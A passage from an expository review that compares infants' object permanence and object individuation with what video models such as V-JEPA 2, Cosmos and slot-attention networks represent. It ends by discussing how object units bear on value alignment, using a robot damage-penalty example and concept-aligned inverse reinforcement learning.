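The large version of VideoMAE, which reconstructs missing pixels, still represented the biggest hidden ball for about 0.3 seconds and smaller balls for less time. Two smaller versions of the model retained almost no information about the hidden balls. Models that predict embeddings are therefore not the only ones that stop representing hidden objects.

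Cosmos generates video piece by piece and gives a probability for each possible next piece. Xie and Alanwar measured how much more probability Cosmos gave to a ball than to an empty space when a box opened, then subtracted the same measure for control scenes. The result is in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the ball's relative likelihood by about 2.7.

| Box | Time hidden | Compared with a box that never held a ball | Compared with a ball that left the picture |
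|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put | 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 |
| Stays put | 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 |
| Moves | 1.07 s | +20.1 | −2.7 |
| Moves | 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 |

Cosmos passed both controls only when the box holding the ball was stationary. When the box moved, Cosmos passed the first control but failed the second, in which the ball left the picture just as the box closed. It then assigned at least as high a probability to a ball being in the box as it did when the ball had gone in. Cosmos had evidently learned that a scene with a ball in it may show a ball again, without connecting the ball to the box.

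### Training a model to keep hidden objects

Xie and Alanwar next trained V-JEPA 2's predictor for 3,000 steps on artificial scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. They left the encoder unchanged. Before this training, the ball counted as present when the box opened in at most 17% of scenes. Afterward, it did in 100% of scenes, for both moving and stationary boxes and for every delay up to 2.93 seconds. In the controls, the figure stayed at or below 2%.

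This success is less impressive because the training scenes came from the same program as the test scenes. With natural video as the background, the share was between 0.85 and 0.97. In the test without a box, the trained predictor also wrongly kept predicting a ball for 1.6 seconds, even when the last frames showed that the ball's path was empty. The researchers describe what it learned as a prior, meaning a general expectation that a hidden ball is still there.

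The same training raised the IntPhys score from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent, which suggests that IntPhys measures permanence. To check, Xie and Alanwar trained other copies of the model on similar scenes without teaching them about the contents of boxes. Objects moved normally in one version, stayed still in another, and appeared at a random place in each frame in a third. The two IntPhys columns use different rules for the number of context frames.

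| Training | Moving ball present after 1.07 s | Ball in a closed box present | IntPhys, two frames (%) | IntPhys, lowest error over several lengths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.00–0.17 | 84.2 | 70.0 |
| Containers | – | 1.00 | 93.3 | 91.4 |
| Normal motion | 0.88 | 0.00–0.30 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| No motion | 0.18 | 0.00–0.30 | 93.8 | 90.6 |
| Random positions | 0.58 | 0.00–0.30 | 88.7 | 91.0 |

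Training without containers raised the score as much, although it did not teach the model to predict a ball in a closed box. With two frames of context, the model trained on motionless scenes scored almost as well as the one trained on normal motion, but it usually lost track of a moving ball within about a second. Even training in which no object stayed in place added 4.5 points, perhaps because the model adapted to computer-drawn scenes. The order of the last two rows depends on the scoring rule.

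The two measures diverged even further in another experiment, in which the researchers trained both the encoder and the predictor partly on real hands closing over coins. On a small set of new clips, the model then distinguished a hand that held a coin from one whose coin had been removed and one that had never held a coin. But its IntPhys score with two frames fell to about 27 per cent in one training run and 31 per cent in another, well below chance.

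A change in IntPhys score is therefore not enough to show that a model has become better or worse at representing hidden objects. To support a claim about permanence, researchers need to test the model's prediction for the hidden location itself, with controls for objects that were never there or that left. The container training also didn't improve the model's scores on IntPhys 2, which ranged from 52.8 to 54.0 per cent before it and from 51.2 to 54.2 per cent after.

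Training on ordinary video helped in some respects. After 16,000 more steps with V-JEPA 2's usual kind of masking, the smallest model continued to represent a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, though it still lost stationary balls in most scenes. When the researchers instead trained the middle-sized model's predictor mostly on gaps that began partway through a clip, the model represented a stationary ball to the end of the test, but after 0.8 seconds it usually placed a moving ball where the ball had last been visible. A model that learns to predict embeddings can therefore keep representing hidden objects, but what it represents depends on its training.

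Xie and Alanwar keep these claims narrow. They used one rendering program for all the ball tests and have not run the two-world test on real video of objects going out of sight. They did not test newer versions of V-JEPA or any model with an explicit memory or slots, and they did not check whether the extra training harmed the model's other abilities. Their version of the lowest-error rule gives V-JEPA 2 only 70 per cent on IntPhys, well below published scores, so they use it only to compare their own models. Because they used the original IntPhys videos, the rendering shortcut may have affected all of these scores.

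### How long infants and models keep a hidden object

In the rotating-screen experiment, five-month-olds had to keep the box in mind for a few seconds at most. Search tasks show more clearly how the length of time infants can remember a hidden object changes with age. In 1985 Adele Diamond tested infants who had learned to find a toy in one place and then saw someone hide it in another. At seven and a half months, a delay of less than two seconds was enough to make them search the old place, while at twelve months it took more than ten seconds. These delays probably underestimate memory, because the infant also has to resist repeating a reach that worked before.

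| Viewer and hidden object | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, moving ball, most of the picture visible | Less than 0.3 s |
| V-JEPA 2, ball in a closed box | Less than about 0.5 s |
| VideoMAE, large moving ball | About 0.3 s |
| Cosmos, ball in a stationary box | At least 2.1 s |
| V-JEPA 2 after container training, ball in a box | At least 2.9 s |
| Infants of 7½ months, toy in a new hiding place | Less than 2 s |
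| Infants of 12 months, toy in a new hiding place | More than 10 s |

The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but infants and the model clearly differ in two ways. Without training on the task, V-JEPA 2 loses track of a moving object in less time than a ball takes to roll behind a cereal box. It also handles only three or four seconds of video at a time and carries nothing over to the next clip, so even a perfect V-JEPA could not match a one-year-old.

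A longer memory alone would not be enough. Villar-Corrales and colleagues based a test on the game in which someone hides a ball under one of three cups and moves the cups around. The viewer first learns from examples which sound goes with which movement, and must then work out from sounds alone where the ball ends up. Given two possible endings, people chose the correct one 84.4 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon chose correctly 50.8 per cent of the time, and no model beat chance. Argon did better than chance on two easier tasks that also linked sounds to events, but it could succeed in those without following the order of the movements. In the cup game, each move changes what the next one does, so the viewer has to update the ball's position while it is hidden.

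## Whether one object or two is represented

A viewer can expect to find a toy behind a screen without knowing how many toys are there. When objects come into view one at a time, the viewer has to decide whether each is a new object or one seen earlier. Infants could decide this from where the objects have been and how they moved, or from what they look like.

### An empty gap between two screens

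In 1986, Spelke and Kestenbaum tested whether infants use place and path to tell one object from two. As Xu and Carey describe the experiment, four-month-olds faced two screens with a gap between them. An object came out from the outer edge of the left screen and went back, then an identical object did the same at the right screen. Nothing crossed the gap. Once the infants had habituated, the experimenters removed the screens to show either one object or two. Infants looked longer at one, although they would otherwise have preferred to look at two. One object could not have reached the second screen without crossing the gap, so the infants seem to have inferred that there were two.

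*Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy* (Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues, 1995) reports two experiments of this kind, also with infants of about four months. One group saw a cylinder travel the whole way, including through the gap. Another group saw the gap stay empty, and a control group saw only the final displays. The table shows each group's log looking time for two cylinders minus its log looking time for one, so a negative number means the group looked longer at one.

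| What infants saw first | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A cylinder crosses the gap | +0.33 | +0.42 |
| Final displays only | +0.15 | +0.19 |
| The gap stays empty | −0.19 | +0.07 |

In the first experiment's final display, the single cylinder swept across the whole stage while the two cylinders moved and paused, so infants might have been matching patterns of movement instead of counting. The second experiment made the movements alike. Infants who had seen the cylinder cross the gap still differed reliably from those who had seen the gap stay empty, but the empty-gap group no longer differed reliably from the control group. Four-month-olds are clearly sensitive to whether a path is continuous, but the evidence that an empty gap leads them to expect exactly two objects is weaker.

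In another experiment, a cylinder moved at a steady speed behind one wide screen and reappeared on time. Adults had no consistent impression of a single object, and infants gave no sign of expecting one either. Researchers in the 1970s found nearly the opposite when they watched infants' eyes follow moving objects. At five months, tracking broke down when an object reappeared too soon, but not when it failed to appear in a gap. Spelke and colleagues suggest that different processes may guide where infants look for an object and how many objects they take there to be.

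### A duck and a ball behind one screen

Xu and Carey repeated the split-screen event with 24 ten-month-olds before testing whether infants of that age can also use differences in appearance to tell how many objects there are. Twelve infants saw nothing cross the gap between the screens, and looked longer at one toy than at two. The other twelve saw a single toy cross the gap, and tended to look longer at two. This second group may have expected one toy, or may have found a second toy new after seeing the same one repeatedly.

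In the main experiment, with 48 infants, a single screen covered the whole area. A yellow rubber duck came out on one side and went back, and then a white foam ball came out on the other side and went back. An adult concludes that there are two toys, because one toy does not turn into another. Sixteen infants saw this event. Another sixteen saw it after the experimenter had brought out both toys together for about three seconds. The last sixteen saw only the outcomes. The table includes a later experiment with twelve-month-olds and more familiar objects.

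| Age and event | Looking at one (seconds) | Looking at two (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months, identical toys, baseline | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 10 months, identical toys, empty gap | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| 10 months, different toys, baseline | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| 10 months, different toys, one at a time | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| 10 months, different toys, first seen together | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 12 months, different toys, baseline | 8.1 | 11.5 |
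| 12 months, different toys, one at a time | 8.7 | 7.7 |

Infants find a duck and a ball together more interesting than either toy alone. An infant who expects two toys should lose this preference, because a single toy would be surprising. Of the sixteen ten-month-olds who had seen the toys one at a time, fifteen still looked longer at two toys. Among those who had first seen the toys together, only five looked longer at two.

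Two further experiments rule out simple explanations for the failure. In one, the experimenters left each toy standing in view for a while. Looking times fell when the same toy kept appearing but not when a duck and a ball alternated, so infants had noticed the difference. They still preferred two toys at the end, as the baseline group did. In the other, infants saw things they knew from home, such as a bottle and a ball, until they had fully habituated. Those who saw them one at a time still looked longer at two (7.0 seconds against 5.6), while those who also saw them together did not (7.0 against 7.7). The second result also addresses a concern about the main experiment, where the successful group had looked for less time from the start and might simply have taken things in faster.

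Xu and Carey interpret the results through the object-first hypothesis. On this view, infants begin with one general sortal, "physical object", which they use to tell objects apart by place and path, and they acquire sortals such as "duck" and "ball" later. A ten-month-old would then register only that an object came out on the left and an object came out on the right. Xu and Carey compare this to noticing a leaf on the pavement on the way to class and a leaf in about the same place on the way back. An adult usually leaves open whether it is the same leaf.

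Adults also prioritize location and path over appearance when events happen fast enough. If two shapes flash in alternating positions, people see movement between the positions, and they see a red square turn into a green circle if that makes the total movement shorter.

The change at twelve months comes at about the age when children start to understand words. Xu and Carey had parents' reports of which words their infants understood for 23 of the ten-month-olds tested with a ball, bottle, cup and book. By these reports, thirteen infants understood at most one of the four words, and they looked at two objects for 10.1 seconds and at one for 6.3. The ten who understood two or three of the words looked for 6.0 seconds in both cases, much like twelve-month-olds. Words might teach infants which kinds of thing there are, or infants might need to know the kinds before they can learn the words.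 The experiments were not designed to test which explanation is right, and parents are not reliable judges of what a baby understands.

Xu and Carey also describe a way to learn kinds without words. An infant can follow a hand along an unbroken path and notice that its shape changes a great deal, then follow a cup and notice that its shape doesn't. The infant would use place and path to pick out individual objects, and learn from them how an object of each kind can change and still be the same object.

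### Tests that younger infants pass

Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, argue that ten-month-olds can use appearance to tell how many objects are present, but that the duck-and-ball test is too demanding to show it. Once the screen is gone, infants have to recall what happened while it was there and compare that with a different scene, which Wilcox and Baillargeon call event mapping. Event monitoring, in which infants follow a single event and notice when one part of it doesn't fit another, should be easier.

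They first confirmed the age difference with a ball and a box. Infants of eleven and a half months looked at a lone ball for 17.5 seconds if a box had also appeared, and for 9.9 seconds if only a ball had. At nine and a half months the times were 14.1 and 12.1 seconds, not a reliable difference.

They then left the screen standing and changed its width. A ball 10.25 centimetres wide went behind one side, and a box 11.75 centimetres wide came out on the other. Together they were 22 centimetres wide, but the narrow screen was only 21. Ten of twelve adults noticed that it could not hide both. In the control conditions, the infants saw a smaller ball and box that fitted together behind either screen.

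| Objects and screen | 9½ months (seconds) | 7½ months (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Large objects, narrow screen | 31.2 | 28.5 |
| Large objects, wide screen | 16.7 | 15.3 |
| Small objects, narrow screen | 17.4 | 15.4 |
| Small objects, wide screen | 19.1 | 19.2 |

The narrow screen could hide either large object, but not both at once. The event would seem odd only to an infant who took the ball and the box to be two objects, both behind the screen at the same time. An infant who saw one object that was sometimes a ball and sometimes a box would have had no reason to look longer. The groups had only six or seven infants each, but the pattern appeared at both ages.

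Wilcox and Baillargeon also question Xu and Carey's interpretation of an experiment in which identical toys appeared on the two sides of one screen. Infants afterwards looked longer at two toys (7.1 seconds) than at one (4.8 seconds), as if they had expected one. Xu and Carey discounted this result because it did not differ reliably from that of a separate baseline group. But the baseline infants were seeing the toys for the first time and looked much longer at everything. The infants who saw the full event had looked equally long at one object and two on their own earlier trials. If those trials are the better comparison, ten-month-olds treat a matching appearance as evidence of a single object.

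Infants younger than twelve months can pass even the original test, in which the screen comes down, if the objects differ in certain ways. Lin and colleagues review studies in which infants of nine or ten months expected two objects after seeing a doll and a toy dog, or a flying bee and a block carried by a hand. They also succeeded with two identical-looking balls when one moved by itself and the other was carried by a hand.

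Adults can also help infants recognize that there are two objects. Nine-month-olds succeeded with a duck and a ball when the experimenter named each one as it appeared. Ten-month-olds succeeded when someone greeted them and showed them what each object did, such as a radio that played a tune and a lamp that flashed. Even four-month-olds expected two objects after watching an experimenter squash sponges with one tool and pick them up with another.

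These results are hard to reconcile with the strictest form of the object-first hypothesis, which is that "physical object" is the only sortal young infants have. Xu and Carey had left open whether infants would succeed with sharper contrasts, such as one between a living thing and an inanimate one. Their work led to a theory that Lin and colleagues call the kind account. In its current version, infants start with a few broad kinds, such as "human-like" and "self-propelled", and then learn about narrower ones from words and functions.

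### Two systems that have to agree

The kind account does not easily explain two other findings. Twelve-month-olds can use "ball" to tell a ball from a bottle, yet they fail to represent two objects when the objects are both balls and differ in size, pattern and colour. If they know that a ball's size and pattern don't suddenly change, they should represent two.

The other finding is that infants who fail to expect two objects may not expect even one. Stavans and colleagues showed twelve-month-olds two red cups in turn, one with yellow stripes and one with green dots. The infants were not surprised when the screen came down to show one cup or nothing at all. Infants who had seen the same cup on both sides were surprised by an empty stage. In another experiment, nine-month-olds watched someone lift a toy wolf and a ball in turn from a box, and showed no surprise when someone then shook the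 box and it made no sound. If infants were merely unsure whether there were one or two toys, as Xu and Carey suggest, they should still have expected at least one.

The two-system account, which Stavans, Lin, Baillargeon and others developed, explains this failure as a disagreement between the object-file system and the physical-reasoning system. For a ten-month-old watching the duck and the ball, it runs as follows:

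1. The object-file system opens a file for what the infant is watching. The file holds broad categories, such as "not human" and "inanimate", as well as details such as colour and exact shape.
2. It passes the categories to the physical-reasoning system, which classifies the event as one thing hiding another and gives the screen and the toy their roles.
3. The physical-reasoning system then requests the details that the infant has learned are important when things are hidden. Infants learn this about size by three and a half months, shape by four and a half, pattern by seven and a half and colour by eleven and a half.
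4. A thing keeps its properties when nothing acts on it, so the physical-reasoning system concludes from the different shapes that there are two toys. The object-file system counts only by category and broad location. Both toys are inanimate and both go behind the same screen, so it registers one.
5. While the event continues, the physical-reasoning system guides the infant's expectations. This is why infants notice that a narrow screen could not hide both the ball and the box.
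6. When the screen comes down, the event ends. The infant can store a record of it only if the two systems agree on the number. They do not, so the infant has no record and no expectation about what should be there.

The outcome changes if the experimenter leaves the ball beside the screen before lowering the screen. With one toy beside the screen and the other behind it, the broad difference in location lets the object-file system open a second file. Both systems then represent two objects, and the infant is surprised to find nothing behind the screen. Infants from five and a half months old have passed tests of this kind. Spoken names help for a similar reason, because they give the object-file system two different labels.

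The kind account and the two-system account make different predictions about categories that give little information about what an object is. On the kind account, infants must know that the objects belong to different lasting kinds to represent two objects, whereas on the two-system account, any category is enough if it applies to one object and not the other. Lin and colleagues tested these predictions in 2024 with two groups of 96 infants.

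Fourteen-month-olds watched a hand put one cylinder on a base, and then put a base on another cylinder that differed only in colour and pattern. The first cylinder was therefore supported and the second was a support, though either could have played either role. In the control condition, both cylinders had the same role or never touched the base. The cylinders then came out one at a time from behind a screen, and the screen dropped to reveal one cylinder.

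Nine-month-olds saw a row of three different blocks, then a row of three different cylinders. Other infants saw rows of shoes and cups. The middle object from each row later came out from behind the screen. In the control condition, the experimenters had swapped the middle objects, so each row was mixed. The table shows how long infants looked at the single object, depending on whether two different objects or the same one had come out.

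| Age and preparation | Different objects had appeared (seconds) | Same object had appeared (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months, different roles | 24.2 | 14.8 |
| 14 months, same role or none | 18.4 | 21.5 |
| 9 months, matching rows | 24.4 | 16.5 |
| 9 months, mixed rows | 16.2 | 17.1 |

Infants expected two objects only after the preparation that put the objects in different categories. The result with roles is harder for the kind account to explain, because having once held up a base is not a lasting property of a cylinder. The infants might have learned what each cylinder was for, but Lin and colleagues reply that in earlier studies an object's function depended on how it was made, as with a knife or a rattle, whereas these cylinders were interchangeable.

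The result with rows is less secure. Lin and colleagues excluded 29 infants (16 from the experimental condition and 13 from the control) who looked at the final display for the full 40 seconds allowed. They suspected that these infants had not had enough time to get used to the event. But long looking is also the response the experiment measures, so it would help to know the results with these infants included.

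The account also needs a way to tell categories from details without relying on whether infants succeed. It treats shape as a detail when a nine-month-old sees one block and one cylinder, but treats "block-shaped" as a category after the infant sees three blocks in a row. That is plausible, since the row gives infants a reason to group the blocks. But if theorists can decide afterwards which differences were categorical, they can explain almost any result, much as defenders of the feature-based account can always find some visible difference. The rule that two systems must agree before the infant remembers anything is also inferred from the pattern of successes and failures, and researchers have not yet observed the disagreement directly.

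### More than three objects

Infants can follow only a few objects at once, even when the objects look different and never get mixed up. *Crossing the Boundary* (Reoyo-Serrano, Dimakou et al., 2025) reviews the evidence. When experimenters put crackers into two containers, infants of 10 to 12 months crawl to the one with more if the choice is one versus two or one versus three. They choose at random when it is one versus four, two versus four, or three versus six. Infants of 12 to 14 months can remember up to three objects in a box but fail with four.

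The failure with one and four crackers is the most informative, because an infant who remembered only three of the four would still have chosen that container over the one with a single cracker. Infants seem to have no usable record of the container with four, rather than an incomplete record.

The usual explanation is that infants have one system for following up to about three individuals exactly and another for estimating larger amounts. They can tell eight things from sixteen with the second system, but they cannot compare numbers across the two systems. This limit on comparison may not apply to everything infants count. Reoyo-Serrano and colleagues found that 25 ten-month-olds could learn to tell two syllables from four when each number signalled the side of a screen where a puppet would appear. But an infant can hear that one string of syllables is longer than another without keeping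 a separate record of each syllable, so this result reveals little about how infants keep track of physical objects.

The number of slots in a network also limits how many objects it can represent separately, but this limit works differently from the one in infants. If a scene has more objects than slots, some slots must cover several objects. Every patch is still assigned to a slot, so the network divides the scene more coarsely but does not lose the whole group. Its designers can also raise the limit after training. A network with too many slots tends to split objects into pieces, whereas nothing in the cracker studies suggests that infants count one cracker as two.

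### Whether a slot stays with one object

A slot represents one lasting object only if it tracks the same thing from frame to frame, even after that thing has been hidden or has changed appearance. Slot models often fail at this. A slot tracking a cup may switch to a spoon while another slot takes over the cup. Engineers call this slot swapping, and it happens most when things move fast or partly block one another.

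*Dual-State Slot Attention* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to two features of the standard design. The first is that each slot uses a single list of numbers both to rebuild the current frame and to recognize the same object later. Rebuilding the frame requires details of how the cup looks at this moment, including the shadow that has just fallen on it, but recognizing the cup later requires numbers that don't change with the shadow. The two goals therefore conflict during training.

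The other problem arises when the cup goes behind a box. In each frame, each slot averages over the patches, using weights that the network rescales to add up to 1. Suppose the box fills ten patches, and on each one the box's slot has a weight of 0.95 and the cup's slot has 0.05. After rescaling, both slots give each patch a weight of 0.1, so the cup's slot takes in the appearance of the box as strongly as the box's slot does. By the time the cup reappears, its slot may have become a second slot for the box.

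Tran and colleagues reduce this effect by multiplying each share by the square root of the original weight. In the example, the shares for the cup's slot would then add up to √0.05 ≈ 0.22, and those for the box's slot to √0.95 ≈ 0.97. A slot whose object is out of sight changes less and is more likely to be intact when the object returns. Multiplying by the weight itself would protect the slot more, but it also weakens slots that have moderate weights for their patches.

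The network handles the conflict between the two jobs by giving each slot two lists. The first describes the object's present appearance. The second changes more slowly, taking from the first whatever tends to stay the same, and training it does not affect the first. To find the object in the next frame, the network combines the second list with an estimate of where the object now is.

Tran and colleagues report that their method improves on earlier ones, including SlotContrast, by 3.7 points in the adjusted Rand index on MOVi-D (a set of artificial videos) and 9.7 points on YouTube-VIS. These scores measure how well a model divides up a video, not how often a slot returns to the right object after that object has been hidden. A model could gain points by drawing better outlines around objects that never leave view.

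### What models would make of the duck and the ball

*Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions* (Theuer, Koch and colleagues, 2024) describes CAPRI², a computer model that includes object files and a form of physical reasoning. It learns to recognize events such as reaching and carrying, and it reproduces the ages at which infants begin to look ahead to the thing a hand is about to grasp. But the researchers give the model the position and speed of each of two entities at every moment, so it does not have to infer how many there are. PLATO gets the same advantage from its simulator.

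The designs of models that have to find objects themselves suggest what would happen if researchers showed them the events shown to infants, but these are expectations rather than results.

| Viewer | Identical ducks, empty gap | Duck and ball, one screen |
|---|---|---|
| Infants of 10 months | Two | No clear number |
| Slot model that matches by appearance | Probably one | Probably two |
| Model with a physics engine | Two | Depends on how exactly it records shape |
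| V-JEPA 2 without extra training | No lasting number | No lasting number |

A slot model such as SlotContrast learns to keep each slot's contents similar over time. If a duck goes behind a screen and a ball comes out, the ball matches the duck's slot poorly, so a spare slot should take it. Two identical ducks are harder to separate, because the second matches the first duck's slot almost perfectly and nothing in the design requires an object to cross the space between two screens to get from one to the other. The difference in position might still weaken the match, since the embeddings carry some information about where each patch is. If it doesn't, the model would represent two objects in the duck-and-ball case, where ten-month-olds fail to, but only one in the identical-duck case, where they correctly represent two.

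ADEPT, the model with a physics engine, should represent two objects when the gap stays empty, since no simulated object can cross it unseen. With the duck and the ball, the result would depend on the model's settings. ADEPT estimates only an object's rough shape, so it might treat a duck and a ball of about the same size as one object. This would resemble the infants' failure, but ADEPT would fail because it measures shape poorly, whereas the infants had noticed the difference.

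V-JEPA 2 has no object slots or object files to count, so researchers would have to compare its prediction errors when the screen comes down to reveal one toy and when it reveals two. Since the model usually loses track of a single hidden ball within a second, it is unlikely to keep a count of two. High scores on the original IntPhys videos do not contradict this, because in a typical set the objects are visible before the screen rises, so the viewer can count them by location alone. Xu and Carey's ten-month-olds also succeeded in that condition.

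## Whether these are the units people attach value to

How many objects are counted in a scene matters more for a household robot than for an infant or a video model, because an instruction or penalty that mentions objects applies only to the things the robot treats as objects. Suppose a robot loses one point for every object it damages, and it drops a stack of four plates, breaking them all. It loses four points if it treats each plate as an object, but only one if it treats the stack as a single object. SpelkeNet outlined a whole stack as one object when researchers poked the bottom item.

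The count also affects what the robot does. If it carries the plates in a stack, it has a 10 per cent chance of dropping the stack and breaking every plate. If it carries them one at a time, it has a 1 per cent chance of breaking each plate, but it loses 0.05 points for the time taken by each of the three extra trips.

| How the robot counts the stack | Expected cost of one trip | Expected cost of four trips |
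|---|---|---|
| Four objects | 0.10 × 4 = 0.40 | 4 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.19 |
| One object | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.19 |

A robot that is penalized for each object it damages will move four stacked plates one at a time if it counts each plate as an object. If it counts the stack as one object, it will risk carrying all four at once. After one plate cracks, breaking the other three adds no penalty, because the stack already counts as damaged.

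If someone asks a robot to wash "her bear", the request depends on which bear it is, not on how many there are. If the robot's units are groups of similar-looking patches, an identical bear from a shop would satisfy the request. If the robot loses track of the bear in a closed laundry basket, as V-JEPA 2 loses track of a ball in a closed box, nothing in its model corresponds to her bear while the lid is shut.

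### Inferring what someone wants from how they see the task

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue formally that a machine cannot reliably learn what people value unless it takes account of the concepts they are using. Their setting is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and works out which rewards would explain the actions. The usual version computes

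P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R) · P(R),

where R stands for the rewards and ∝ means "is proportional to". It assumes that the person knows what each action will lead to. Rane and colleagues assume that people plan with a construal, a simplified version of the task that leaves out some of its details. The program then has to infer the rewards and the construal, T̃, together:

P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃).

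In their example, Alice wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food chain. Suppose that on two trips the bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building, and she goes to the chain. On a third trip nothing is in the way, and she goes to the bakery. The probabilities below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that the four hypotheses are equally likely beforehand and that Alice does what the true hypothesis predicts 95 per cent of the time.

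| Hypothesis about Alice | First closed trip | Second closed trip | Open trip | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows the building is unlocked | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| Prefers the bakery, doesn't know | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.857 |
| Prefers the chain, knows | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Prefers the chain, doesn't know | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

The usual method includes only the two hypotheses in which Alice knows about the building, and assigns a 95 per cent probability to her preferring the chain. A program that includes all four hypotheses assigns a probability of about 90 per cent to her preferring the bakery.

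Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much value the usual method can lose. They compare two ways of acting on the real task, one learned with the person's construal taken into account and one learned without it. The difference in what they earn is at most

γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · D.

Here γ is the discount, the factor by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay, and R_max is the largest reward for one step. D is the largest mismatch between what an action really leads to and what the person assumes, summed over the possible outcomes. With a discount of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.1, the most reward the person could lose is 0.9 × 1 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9. Someone who earned the maximum at every step forever would collect 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so almost all of the possible reward could be lost. This can happen even though a mismatch of 0.1 is small, equivalent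 to believing that a step always succeeds when it really succeeds 95 per cent of the time. With a discount of 0.5, the same mismatch could reduce the reward by at most 0.2 out of a possible 2.

The formula gives an upper limit on the loss, which can be high even when the loss is small. The limit is also uninformative in cases like Alice's. Someone who mistakes an open door for a wall is completely wrong about one step, so D is 2 and the limit is 180, eighteen times the most anyone could earn.

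The simulations are better evidence that the problem arises. Rane and colleagues built mazes from blue blocks, each three squares by three. Most squares are solid, but some blocks contain paler squares, called notches, that a person can walk through. One simulated walker preferred a pink goal to a yellow one but didn't know about notches, so it reached the pink goal in only one of three mazes. The usual method confidently inferred a preference for yellow. The joint method inferred the preference for pink, and did as well as the usual method when the walker understood notches.

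They then showed replays of the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. In three of the four scenarios, 98 or 99 per cent answered correctly, and in the difficult one 70 per cent did. The joint method's answers correlated with people's at 0.97 and the usual method's at 0.76, though each figure is based on only four scenarios. The instructions warned participants that walkers might overlook notches. People can evidently use someone else's view of a task once they know it may differ from their own, but the study doesn't show how often they would think of this unprompted.

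The mazes are partly about units, since a walker who overlooks the notches treats nine squares as one solid block. In the successful simulations, the observer knows about the notches but can also represent a walker who doesn't. The argument therefore supports the claim that an observer must be able to represent the other person's units, whether or not it uses them itself. This is slightly weaker than the claim that their concepts must match. The designers supplied both possible construals here, and Rane and colleagues accept that a real scene has far too many features for anyone to list them all.

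The formula measures only mistakes about what actions lead to, so it does not cover the problem with the plates, which is a mismatch in what the reward counts. The robot and its owner may agree exactly about what will happen if the stack falls, making D and the limit on lost value both zero, yet disagree by a factor of four about how much damage there would be.

### The case for bodies that move together

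If a machine has to represent the units people use, connected bodies that move as wholes are a reasonable place to start. Infants and adults both pick them out, and they seem to make language possible. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) recall a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A speaker of an unknown language points towards a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word could mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and more pointing won't settle which. If speaker and listener both divide scenes into lasting, connected bodies, "rabbit" is the obvious guess.

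Wentworth and Lorell (2024) calculate in *Natural Latents: The Concepts* that there are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort all possible one-megabyte images into those that show a dog and those that don't. Someone choosing among them by examples alone would need about 2^8,000,000 labelled pictures, but people usually grasp what "dog" means from one to five. They must therefore have narrowed the candidates to a small set before they heard the word.

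Children can then build other concepts on the concept of a body. Xu and Carey point out that a large difference in size between two sightings is good evidence of two chairs but not of two plants, because plants grow. To learn this, a child has to follow individual plants and chairs over time.

The claim that people across cultures pick out much the same bodies is more of an inference. Xu and Carey, for example, recruited their infants through birth records in towns around Boston. But if infants pick out bodies before they have words or customs, people everywhere should begin with much the same ones.

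### Persons, places and loose parts

A program that tracked only physical bodies would miss much of what people care about. It could follow a car into a crusher and report that the object was still there, although the car no longer existed. Xu and Carey pair this example with that of a man who dies and so ceases to exist, although his body remains. If the program penalized only damage to bodies, the penalty would not apply to a death that left the body unmarked.

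People also value gardens and childhood homes, which are among the immovable things that Venkatesh and colleagues removed from SpelkeBench. Other valued things have parts that don't hold together. A robot that mixed up the pieces of two jigsaw puzzles would ruin both puzzles without damaging any piece. Sometimes people care only about what kind of thing they get. Someone who asks for a clean cup will take any clean cup, and someone who asks for sugar wants an amount of a substance that, like sand, does not come in countable bodies.

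In other cases people value one particular object and would not accept a duplicate, and even young children do this. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, Hood and Bloom (2008) showed children a machine that appeared to copy objects. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, the machine was really a conjurer's cabinet, and the children were between three and six years old. They were less willing to accept an identical replacement for an attachment object, such as the blanket they slept with, than for a favourite toy. In a second study, children often valued a possession of Queen Elizabeth II more than its copy but showed no such preference with another kind of valuable object, so they evidently did not assume that originals are always better.

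Children also distinguish identical objects by who owns them. *Identical but not interchangeable* (2016) reports three experiments with 312 preschool children. The children heard about someone who took one of two identical objects and left the other for a peer. They found this acceptable if he took his own, but not if he took the peer's. They also thought that a theft victim could take back her own property, but not an identical object that belonged to the thief. HuffPost describes an experiment in which children of two and three preferred the toy assigned to them over two others just like it, even though the two-year-olds had trouble saying which toy was theirs.

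In *Human infants can override possessive tendencies to share valued items with others*, 33 of 48 infants acted possessively towards a treasured object from home, compared with 16 of 48 towards a common object. The treasured objects, mostly stuffed animals, were also more familiar, so the difference does not show that infants would refuse a copy of their treasured object.

Adults in different cultures don't attach the same value to original objects. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* compares the value that about thirty people in the United States and thirty in India placed on originals and identical duplicates.

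| Object | US, original | US, duplicate | India, original | India, duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity's sweater | 78.5 | 28.6 | 59.9 | 49.1 |
| Dinosaur bone | 83.6 | 43.9 | 73.0 | 45.0 |
| Moon rock | 79.8 | 49.0 | 76.0 | 44.0 |

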